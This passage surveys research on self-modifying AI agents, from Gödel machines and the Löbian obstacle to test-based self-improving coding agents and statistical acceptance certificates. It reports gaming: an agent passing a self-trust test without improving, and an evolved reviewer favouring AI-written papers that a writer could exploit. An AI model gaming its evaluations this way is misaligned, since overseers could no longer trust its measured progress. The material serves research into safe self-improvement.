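Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine has this difficulty. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose default is to remain one. If it considers a successor that uses the same formal system, it can't prove that system consistent, so it can't use the general argument that the successor's later rewrites will be good. Schmidhuber is right that a sound machine would not make the first rewrite without a proof that takes the later ones into account, but being unable to prove consistency makes that proof much harder to find.

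The strict target theorem also poses a less obvious difficulty. The incumbent with a 4-step cycle would earn 33,316 rewards by switching now to a 3-step program without a searcher. But if the incumbent's formal system were inconsistent, its searcher might soon find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that it should adopt some other program. By luck, that program might have a 2-step cycle, which could earn almost 50,000. The incumbent can't prove its system consistent, so it can't rule this out, and therefore can't prove that switching to the 3-step program is better.

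The machine must prove the target theorem before it accepts an upgrade, so it has to deal with every possibility it cannot exclude. These include gaining from a mistake in its own reasoning, even though that seems a strange reason to reject an upgrade.

The machine can overcome this difficulty if it can prove that no program could earn more than the 3-step program. That limit also covers any program the searcher might adopt by mistake, so the machine could prove that switching now is no worse than not switching, which is all the relaxed target theorem requires. The successor has no searcher, so the machine does not have to trust any later proofs.

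Fallenstein and Soares therefore slightly overstate the limit when they conclude that a Gödel machine could rewrite itself only into machines with weaker systems. Under the relaxed theorem, it could also accept a successor that makes the same later rewrites at the same times and earns more in between. It cannot use the general argument to justify a successor that uses the same system to find further improvements sooner, or to find ones the incumbent would have missed.

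## Ways of restoring trust in a successor's reasoning

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on only a few properties of provability, such as a system's ability to prove that it has proved something. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy share these properties, so they become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. An agent therefore can't regain trust in its successor just by adding an axiom that its own reasoning is sound, and every repair has to give something up. The paper presents two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

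### A soundness axiom that counts down

In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe parametric polymorphism, a method that Benja Fallenstein had proposed. The incumbent and all its successors use one formal system, T_κ. It includes ordinary arithmetic and a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa), which stands for a whole number that the system never specifies. For every statement φ about κ, T_κ has this axiom:

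If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

Consider again the warehouse robot that could not certify its successor. It now takes an action only if T_κ proves that the action will lead to no accident in the next κ steps. Otherwise it switches itself off for good. It wants to spend one step installing a successor that follows the same rule, and it can reason as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to worry about.
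2. If κ is more than 0, the installation takes up one step, and the robot can check directly that this step is safe.
3. The successor will then act only if T_κ proves that its action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. Together these make κ safe steps, which is what the rule requires.

The successor can use the same argument to install another program, and so on without end. Weaver notes that no agent in such a sequence falls below a deductive strength set at the start.

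Induction on κ shows that T_κ is safe to use. The axiom is trivially true when κ is 0, so if the underlying arithmetic is sound, everything T_κ proves is true in that case. The axiom is then true when κ is 1, because it relies only on the case of 0, and the same argument applies to each larger value of κ. An action that T_κ proves safe for κ steps is therefore safe for any number of steps.

T_κ cannot prove even that κ is more than 0. If it could, the axiom would let it conclude that it never proves 0 = 1, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. According to a comment under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post about an extension of the method, later agents in the sequence never discover anything about κ, including whether it has run out, and can always accept a successor like themselves.

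The drawback is that the agent's goals must fit the countdown. To leave a delivery to its successor, the robot would have to prove that the parcel will arrive even if κ is 0, and in that case the axiom gives it no reason to trust the successor. A deadline solves this. The robot can aim to prove that if κ is at least 100, the parcel will arrive within 100 steps. One step later, the successor must prove the same thing with 99 in place of 100, and the axiom lets the robot infer its own claim from the existence of that proof. Without a deadline, the agent can't justify leaving any task to a later version. This protects it from the procrastination paradox, in which each version leaves the task to the next, but it also rules out useful delays.

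### A machine-checked version

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related idea in software. HOL, or higher-order logic, is the language of a family of proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs as people write them. They work with two copies of the logic, an outer HOL and an inner HOL that is described within it. The incumbent would reason in outer HOL about proofs that its successor writes in inner HOL.

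To trust those proofs, the incumbent needs two things. One is a soundness theorem, which states that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that satisfies its axioms. The other is a model in which each inner statement means the same as its outer counterpart. The software can certify this match for almost any expression by working up from its smallest parts. For "x + 1", it proves that the inner version denotes the inner counterpart of the value of x + 1. Together, the theorem and the model give "if φ is provable, then φ".

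By Gödel's theorem, restoring trust in a successor's reasoning requires an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual operations of set theory cannot build it from smaller ones. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein worked, Kumar had earlier needed to assume a model of set theory, and the two researchers derived such a model from a simpler axiom.

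Inner HOL cannot use the large-cardinal assumption again, so this version supports only one handover. To allow more, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, a technique they call model polymorphism. A position in the hierarchy has roughly the same role as κ in T_κ. They intend model polymorphism for verifying that a system always keeps some safety property even though it can replace all of its code, including the code that makes replacements.

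The HOL paper does not include a verified self-updating program. An anonymous reviewer for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy pointed out that it contains no worked example of one, and that the software apparently lacked a checker that could run inside HOL and examine a successor's proofs. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed and reported that follow-on work had been slow because HOL itself needed more development.

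### Counting the steps to a loss

A forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, reduces the problem to a program X that must answer one of two questions. The first is whether it would like some chocolate, and the second is whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts also says yes, every successor they accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. To keep the problem simple, the post assumes that X can instantly find out whether Peano arithmetic proves any given statement.

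X could win by refusing every successor, or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but then it could never improve. If X instead accepts a successor Y only when Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner, the Löbian obstacle prevents X from accepting even itself.

An obvious way around this is to have X accept Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X would then accept itself, since the statement is trivial when Y is X. But it would also accept every other program:

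1. By definition, a winner accepts only winners. So if X accepts Y, then "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" is true, and Peano arithmetic proves this.
2. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that X accepts Y. It then also proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", which is exactly the condition for X to accept Y.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that X accepts Y, then X accepts Y".
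4. By Löb's theorem, it proves that X accepts Y, and X does accept it.

The argument holds for any Y, so X accepts even programs that refuse chocolate, which makes X a loser. The statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" is true of these programs only because X is not a winner.

The post's solution is for X to say yes to chocolate and accept Y only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. (One commenter took these to be steps of computation and proposed a successor that runs X to the end and then refuses chocolate. That program loses in one step, however long it runs.) The induction that makes the rule safe assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound:

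1. X always says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step.
2. Any Y that X accepts provably can't lose sooner than X, so Y can't lose in one step either.
3. X could lose in two steps only by accepting a program that loses in one, so X can't lose in two steps.
4. Therefore Y can't lose in two steps, X can't lose in three, and so on forever.

The argument that defeats the simpler rule fails here. If X accepts Y and X can't lose in n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in n − 1 steps, but the rule requires n. X still accepts itself and every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner.

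Wei Dai suggested a variant in which X accepts Y only if Y provably says yes to chocolate and accepts no successor that X would refuse. This is also safe, but each generation must be at least as choosy as the last. According to the post, there is a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Dai's rule rejects.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a follow-up from May 2025, has the incumbent prove that each later program will come with its own proof of safety, rather than prove that all later programs will be safe. The post defines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in this same sense. A program that accepts exactly the provably good successors can prove itself good, because it only has to show that whatever it accepts is provably good, and its acceptance rule already requires that.

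This program still rejects a successor that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists. To accept such a successor, it would have to infer "this is provable" from "it is provable that this is provable", which requires the same kind of trust it lacks. The post calls the method brittle because its author had to place the extra layer of proof exactly where the next search would occur.

### Beliefs about future beliefs

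If an agent assigns probabilities instead of proving statements, it can express partial trust in itself. In 2013, Paul Christiano and three colleagues proposed a way to do this, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains. Let P(φ) be the probability the agent assigns to φ. The main principle is:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

If Christiano's agent gives a statement a probability between 60% and 80%, it is certain that it does so. This principle applies only to ranges. An agent that always knew its exact probabilities would contradict itself over the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", which is true if the agent gives it 29% and false if the agent gives it 30%. Christiano's agent gives the sentence a probability of almost exactly 30%. It also thinks there is a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it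 is slightly above. These beliefs are consistent because the sentence is true exactly when its probability is below 30%.

The result shows that such an assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. It also concerns what the agent knows about its own beliefs, not whether those beliefs are accurate. According to the post, nobody had yet worked out how a self-modifying agent would use the result. The procrastination paradox later appeared in a system of this kind.

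Commenters also found that the principle does not prevent some bad decisions. Let G be the sentence "the agent gives G a probability below 0.1". The agent gives G a probability of about 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, while option B always pays 5. A is worth about 9, so it is the better choice. But if the agent is almost certain that it will choose B, the principle does not constrain what the agent believes would be true if it chose A. Conditional on choosing A, the agent might give G a probability of 0.6. A would then seem to be worth only 4, and the agent would choose B, as it expected. An agent that was sure it would never rewrite itself could reject a good successor in the same way.

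Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016. It can be computed, though not quickly. Demski and colleagues explain it in terms of betting. In classical probability theory, a rational agent never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But an agent that hasn't worked out every consequence of what it knows can always lose to somebody who has. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit, taking into account how much computation the exploiter needs.

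A comment under *Working through a small tiling result* describes the self-trust that logical induction provides. Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of working, and learns only that after another day's thought it will put the chance at 90%. In the long run, a logical inductor learns to move to about 90% at once, without seeing the reasons. This is like accepting a proof without reading it, which Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from doing in general.

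The inductor's guarantee holds only in the long run. It allows a finite number of mistakes, so an agent that runs for 100,000 steps could make a mistake at every one of them. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee is also about the same inductor at a later time, so it doesn't directly cover a successor that reasons by a new method.

Another difficulty with using probabilities is that small risks accumulate over many successors. If each handover has a 0.5% chance of producing an unsafe program, the chance that 1,000 handovers are all safe is about 0.7%. One commenter suggests requiring the risk to shrink with each generation. If it starts at 0.5% and halves at each handover, the total risk stays below 1% however many handovers there are. But each generation can then accept only half as much doubt about its successor as the previous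 generation did.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a reasoner that weighs informal arguments instead of relying on proofs. If the reasoner learned that there is a convincing argument that some quantity is large, it could raise its estimate without seeing the argument. The paper suggests that such a reasoner could plausibly trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply. It doesn't develop the idea further because it is unclear how the reasoner would work.

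### Acting without a proof of soundness

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that no repair is needed. The theorems of a formal system are true or false only when somebody connects its symbols to things in the world. A chess program that doesn't know about castling may reason correctly from its rules and still be wrong about the game. The post says that no system can guarantee this connection from the inside, so every agent that acts on its reasoning already relies on a belief that the reasoning is sound. That belief is outside the formal system and applies equally to another program's proofs. The agent can hold it with less than certainty and revise it when the reasoning leads to false conclusions.

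A critic in the comments replies that this only moves the obstacle. Let the agent's formal system be L, and let L′ be L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust a successor that uses only L, but not one that also acts on the extra belief, as its own future self would.

The author answers that the successor's beliefs don't matter, as long as it acts only on valid proofs in L. The critic objects that an incumbent that relies on L′ but limits its successor to L makes the successor a weaker reasoner than itself. The critic adds that if the incumbent also acts only on proofs in L, it can't prove in L that handing over control is a good idea. The author responds that a definition of trust under which agents cannot trust themselves must be a bad definition.

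The critic later admitted to having been too stubborn about the definition of trust, and noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem seems to present an obstacle. But the critic still did not understand the proposal. The objection seems right to me as a point about design, because the post does not give a rule that turns the belief in soundness into a decision to switch. If the rule treats the belief as certain, the problem with L′ returns. If it treats the belief as uncertain and open to revision, the agent relies on evidence about how its reasoning has performed rather than on a proof.

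Weaver suggests a more concrete compromise, in which the successor may think but not act. The successor sends its conclusions to the incumbent, which keeps control of the motors and judges each conclusion as it arrives instead of vouching for all of them beforehand. The drawback is that the machine can't rewrite the part of its code that acts.

Two of Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that the obstacle matters in practice. One thought it probably wouldn't trouble agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this reviewer's comments and noted that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. The other reviewer expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helps. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work.

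### When an agent endorses its own design

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once in a fair world, meaning one where utility depends only on what the agent outwardly does. For any policy that includes a self-rewrite, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one. For example, a robot could use a soldering iron today to rewire itself to turn left tomorrow, or it could pretend to use the iron and turn left tomorrow anyway. The two policies have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewrite.

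Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance has no later decisions to trust. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions.

The theorems concern an agent that makes one choice at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it chose red the first time, red is the better choice now. This agent would gain by rewriting itself to choose green every time, so the theorems must assume that such problems don't arise.

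In the main theorem, the agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not what it will choose. Suppose a delivery robot can take a northern road tomorrow and deliver 8 parcels, or a southern road and deliver 10. It could rewire itself today to go south and deliver 10. If it expects its later self to pick the better road, it also expects to deliver 10 by leaving the choice open, so rewiring gains nothing. But if it thought there was a 20% chance that its later self would pick the wrong road, it would expect to deliver only 9.6 parcels on average by leaving the choice open, and would prefer to rewire itself.

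The theorem excludes that second case by assuming that the agent values "whatever I judge best at the time" at least as highly as the best specific choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. They also assume that each self-rewrite fixes only one later choice and cannot force further rewrites. They expect others can relax this limit but not remove it, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good.

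They present these theorems as sketches and want to make them more realistic by replacing perfect calculation with something like logical induction. They conjecture that a similar theorem would hold if an inductor's beliefs met certain extra conditions. No proof of that conjecture appears to have been published by October 2026.

### Trustworthy, no worse, or better

The target theorem compares a successor with the incumbent, but most of these repairs concern something else.

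| Repair | What it can show | Does it show that the successor is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric and model polymorphism | The successor will stay safe or meet a deadline | No, unless the goal itself includes a comparison |
| Counting steps to a loss | The successor can't lose sooner than the incumbent | No, only that it is no worse in this respect |
| Proving that proofs will exist | The successor accepts only provably good programs | No, only that it is trustworthy |
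| Logical induction | The agent's later beliefs deserve its trust, in the long run | No, though an agent could use those beliefs to compare programs |
| Belief in soundness outside the system | Valid proofs lead to truths, if the belief is correct | No |
| Demski's theorems | Rewriting itself would gain the agent nothing | No; under their assumptions, no permitted rewrite is better |

In the chocolate game, a program that accepts chocolate and rejects every successor is a winner, so the step-counting rule accepts it, even though the program ends all further improvement. Demski's theorems imply that the strict target theorem is false for every rewrite they cover. Their model has no penalty for computation time, so a program that makes the same choices in half the time has no advantage.

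*A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* shows how an agent can pass a test of self-trust without improving. In each round of its game, the agent must answer a hard mathematical question and name a successor. The agent first ignores the question and searches for a subprogram to which all its copies could hand over the work. Every copy runs the same search with the same result, so the agent can predict this part of its successors' behaviour exactly. The subprogram then answers the question using Peano arithmetic and names the original agent as its successor. The author concludes that a better version of the problem should require real self-improvement, but doesn't know how to formalise that. *Embedded Agency* likewise treats building a more intelligent successor as a harder version of the problem.

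Still, restored trust can supply a missing step in a proof that a successor is better. For example, the faster proof checker would let a successor examine 50 extra proposals that the incumbent could not certify as harmless. If the incumbent can trust the checker's verdicts, it can conclude that any rewrite the successor accepts will be an improvement, so the only possible loss from the extra proposals is the resources used to install the checker.

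To prove that the successor is better, the incumbent must also show that the extra proposals are likely to contain something useful. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of being an improvement worth 1,000 points, and installing the checker lowers the agent's score by 50 points. The 50 extra proposals then have about a 39% chance of including at least one improvement, so the expected gain is at least 390 points, well above the 50 lost. But the agent must get the 1% figure from its axioms about the world or from its experience with earlier proposals, and none of the repairs provides it.

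## The case for testing instead of proving

A coding agent consists of a large language model and a harness, which is the ordinary code, instructions and tools around the model. Suppose a programmer adds a tool that searches a project's files. The agent will probably fix more bugs, but a proof of this would need axioms describing how the model, with its billions of learned numbers, responds to the tool. It would also need a formal definition of a good fix for any bug a user might report. Nobody can currently supply either. A test needs only some old bugs and two copies of the agent, one with the tool and one without.

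Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help, unless one makes restrictive assumptions about the system. For example, a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another, because the tool's effect depends on the model's training and on the task. They do not derive this impossibility, but their example shows how much a proof of improvement would have to cover.

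The machine in *Goedel Machines* requires proof, so it also has to ignore useful changes when its axioms are too weak to prove that they help. An agent that relies on tests can adopt such a change once the results are good enough. It will sometimes adopt a bad one, so the case for testing depends on how often that happens and whether the agent can recover.

### Undoing changes that do not pay

Schmidhuber himself relied on tests before he proposed the Gödel machine. In the 1990s he and his colleagues developed the success-story algorithm for an agent with a single life. The agent rewrites its own code without proof and saves the code it replaced. If reward has not come in faster since the change, it restores the old code.

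Suppose the agent has made rewrites at times v1, v2, … vk and has not undone them. Let R(t) be its total reward up to the present time t. The agent checks whether:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v1)]/(t − v1) < … < [R(t) − R(vk)]/(t − vk)

The average reward since the first rewrite must be higher than the lifetime average, and the average since each later rewrite must be higher still. If the condition fails, the agent undoes the most recent rewrite and checks again, repeating this until the condition holds or no rewrites are left.

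For example, a robot delivers 10 parcels an hour at first, 14 after rewriting itself, and 12 after rewriting itself again, working 100 hours at each rate. Its lifetime average is 12 an hour, its average since the first rewrite is 13, and its average since the second is 12. Because this last average is lower than the one before it, the second rewrite fails, even though the robot is still faster than it was originally. The first rewrite stays, but has to pass again at every later check.

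This method needs no simulator or second robot, and it counts the time the agent spends thinking. But it compares different periods of the agent's life, so it may keep a harmful rewrite made just before the December rush or reject a good one because January is quiet. Restoring the old code also does not undo physical damage that a rewrite has caused.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Developers of coding agents can test each version on its own copy of the same tasks and compare them under the same conditions. They often use SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from real Python projects. People have checked that the bugs are solvable, and each project's own tests determine whether the agent has fixed them.

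In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) had an agent repeatedly edit its own code and measured the results. The agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead of a single current version. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the harness changes. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
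2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and gets more if it does well.
4. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The system did worse when the original agent wrote all the modifications, and when each agent had to build on the latest version. Zhang, Hu and their co-authors think language models have probably seen SWE-bench in training. That may inflate both the starting and final scores on that benchmark, but it cannot by itself explain the rise, because the same model was used throughout.

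If two changes help only in combination, making the first alone may lower the score. A Gödel machine would accept the first change only if it could prove the change worthwhile, which it could not do without foreseeing the second. The archive keeps the lower-scoring version, and a later agent may add the second change.

The developers still have to choose a winner, and the scores can mislead them. Suppose 80 agents can each solve 50% of all tasks, and the developers test each on a random 60. By luck alone, the best will score about 65%. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a search guided by measured scores can also accept revisions that fit only the test tasks or make the agent lose earlier abilities. Testing on new material reduces the first risk. Zhang, Hu and their co-authors report that the features their system discovered also helped with other models and benchmarks.

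### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding will also be good at improving itself. Wang and colleagues found this link weak, and built the Huxley-Gödel Machine to judge an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests, but its two children pass only 39 of 100 between them. Agent B passes 24 of 50, and its two children pass 64 of 100. A has the better score, but B's clade (B and its descendants) has passed 59% of its tests and A's only 46%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually create its next agent from B. It chooses at random, with odds that reflect how likely each clade is to be the best given the results so far, so a clade with few tests can still be chosen.

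On SWE-bench Verified, its best agent scored 56.67%. The best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent scored 50% and 53.33%, not necessarily in that order. Its lead over the better of the two equals two tasks in 60, which is weak evidence on its own. The saving in computing was larger, with 2.38 times fewer processor hours. The Self-Improving Coding Agent also ran into repeated errors after 45% of its budget, which makes the comparison with it less informative. Stronger evidence comes from a test with a different model and a different set of bugs, SWE-bench Lite, where the agent the search found matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

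Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew an agent's clade metaproductivity exactly could make a Gödel machine's decisions about which successors to accept. Clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the agent that would be chosen from the clade (the original agent and its descendants) when the budget runs out. The theorem assumes that tests are repeatable, that the score counts only at the end, that proofs use none of the budget, and that each self-rewrite uses exactly one unit of it.

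These assumptions remove most of the difficulty of Schmidhuber's problem, since his agent must account for the resources its search uses and earn reward throughout its life. The real system also has only an estimate, the clade's pass rate so far, which differs from the expected score of its final agent. In the example, B's clade has a pass rate of 59%, but one of B's children might already pass 66%. The theorem gives a reason to look at descendants, but it does not show that the Huxley-Gödel Machine makes nearly optimal choices.

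### Changing the test during the search

*Hyperagents*, published in March 2026, presents DGM-Hyperagents, a system that extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding. Each version in its archive, called a hyperagent, contains a task agent that does the work and a meta-agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. One task is to write a reward function, the rule that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. During the search, the system scores each agent by how well the robot walks. A final test measures how well the same agent can write a reward function for jumping.

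A search of this kind still needs somebody to supply a fixed test, and for some work none exists. No benchmark can mark a newly written scientific paper automatically, though there are records of papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, use such records to improve the evaluator during the search:

1. For a period called an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and judges every agent.
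2. Meanwhile, the system creates rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the evaluator if it has the better score on those examples.
4. The system erases every result that depended on the old evaluator, because the new one might have judged the work differently.

If each evaluator's measured score is within η of its true score on the fixed examples, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the old evaluator. If η is 3 points, the loss is at most 6 points.

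The table compares the system with a Huxley-style search that keeps its evaluator fixed. Both use the same language model on each task.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks kept out of the search | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot exercises kept out of the search | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% at similar cost, 40.5% at about five times the cost |
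| Average mark for olympiad proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 at about four times the cost |

On DeepSWE, both searches ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The unmodified model passed 68.8% at that setting and 83.0% at high effort, so the self-rewrites gained about as much as raising the reasoning effort did. The improved agent also gained from more effort, reaching 85.7%.

The other two results are harder to interpret. No human reviewer saw the papers, so the experiment shows only that the system learned to write papers that automated reviewers accept. The proof scores have standard errors of about 0.4. If we leave out the system's own grader, its prover averages 4.03, compared with 4.08 for a human-designed prover.

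Iacob and colleagues found that the fixed approach's evolved reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, a fault that a writer trained against it could exploit. They then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting the AI papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

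For reward design, Iacob and colleagues changed the tasks instead of the evaluator by putting progressively larger obstacles in the walking robot's path. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them. They report that this matches the results in *Hyperagents* at roughly a quarter of the cost, though with a different language model.

### A certificate in place of a proof

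None of these searches limits the chance that an accepted change is worthless. Wu and colleagues add such a limit in the Statistical Gödel Machine. The agent may look for successors in any way it likes, but before adopting one it must follow a fixed procedure. For test number k:

1. The agent fixes the successor, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the type of test.
2. It reserves an error share, α_k, before it sees any results.
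3. It compares the two programs on freshly drawn tasks.
4. It adopts the successor only if the results meet a standard that a successor no better than the incumbent would meet with probability at most α_k. It uses up the share either way.

The agent can use old test results to choose a successor, but it needs new ones to confirm that the successor is better. If it chose a program because of a lucky score, reusing that score as confirmation would count the same luck twice.

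The shares must add up to no more than δ, the total risk the designer will accept. One choice is α_k = δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the sum of all the shares is:

δ [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = δ

The agent can therefore test any number of successors. Let F_k be the event that it accepts a successor in test k that is no better than the incumbent. The proof that this will probably never happen takes three steps:

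1. If successor k is no better than the incumbent, the test accepts it with probability at most α_k, whatever happened in earlier tests. If it is better, F_k cannot occur. The probability of F_k is therefore at most α_k.
2. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.
3. The probability that any of F_1, F_2, F_3, … occurs is therefore at most α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + …, which is at most δ.

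The tests do not have to be independent, so an early acceptance may influence every later proposal. If the definition of the score never changes and all self-rewrites go through this procedure, there is at least a 95% chance that the agent's true score never falls. The theorem does not guarantee that the score will rise, since it also holds for an agent that rejects every proposal.

Over a long series of successors, it matters that each one is required to be better than the last, not just about as good. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Feng, Emerson and Simon on updates to medical prediction software, where repeatedly approving "no worse" versions can cause a gradual decline called bio-creep. If a regulator tolerates a loss of half a point of accuracy per update, 20 updates could lower it by 10 points.

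The agent can run the test as a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary £1 and stakes a fraction λ of its money on the successor in each comparison. Each comparison multiplies the agent's money by 1 + λX, where X is the successor's margin over the incumbent, which lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the successor does worse. If the successor is no better, the bets are not favourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching £(1/α) is at most α. The agent can therefore check its money after every comparison and stop as soon as it reaches that target.

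For a share of 2.5%, the target is £40, which takes 21 straight wins to reach at λ = 0.2. The tenth test has a target of £2,200, which takes 43 straight wins at the same λ.

### How the certificate performed

Wu and colleagues tested the procedure on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. Its score was the share of 36 curves for which the estimate fell within a set tolerance. The program started with 16 intervals, and in each of 40 rounds it considered switching to another of the seven allowed numbers, which ranged from 8 to 64. The researchers had calculated every answer beforehand, so they could tell which changes were real improvements.

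They compared four rules. Screening alone adopts a successor if it does better on eight randomly drawn curves. The next two rules use the same screening and then require a confirmation test on up to 1,024 more comparisons, either with a 5% error limit each time or with shares that shrink as above. The last rejects everything. These are the results of 2,000 runs with a tolerance of 10⁻³:

| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
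|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.50% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5% each time | 0.00% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0.00% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0.00% | 47.22% | 0 |

Screening made at least one mistake in most runs, and every run with a mistake included a change that lowered the score. Yet its final score was less than 2 points below those of the two rules that require confirmation, probably because a program that makes a bad change can make a better one in a later round. The certificate prevented the mistakes at 8.9 times the cost, which may not be worthwhile in work where mistakes are easy to reverse.

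The experiment also gives no reason to prefer shrinking shares to a plain 5% test, which did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, screening made no false acceptances in the 2,000 runs and reached the same final score as the certificate, 60.96%, with less than a third of the comparisons.

A second set of simulations shows that the lifetime guarantee can make agents miss real improvements. Wu and colleagues gave agents a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful successors. Depending on the setting, agents using the plain test made a false acceptance in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, and the shrinking shares reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. But nearly all the mistakes this prevented were harmless, because the successors had no effect. When the largest available gain was 0.10, agents with shrinking shares accepted about 0.32 real improvements per run, against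 1.30 with the plain test, a loss of about three quarters.

Part of the loss came from bets that were too large to detect small gains reliably, and part was unavoidable with so little evidence. For a gain of 0.10, the agent's tenth test had a 4.6% chance of succeeding, and no test with the same error share and at most 512 comparisons could have had more than a 14.6% chance.

Wu and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind will eventually stop accepting successors if the evidence in each test is limited. Suppose any set of results is at most C times as likely with the real successor as with one that makes no difference. The chance of accepting the successor in test k is then at most C × α_k, so the expected number of acceptances is at most C × δ, even if the agent runs forever. But in a test of 512 win-or-lose comparisons, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so the theorem gives no useful estimate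 of when progress will stop. An agent can avoid the limit by making its later tests longer.

### Successors that outgrow the data

A successor may pass its tests and still make future learning less reliable. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The agent can rewrite itself to use polynomials of higher degree, which fit the training examples more closely. With 100 examples at different points, a polynomial of degree 99 can reproduce any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent will classify the next point correctly.

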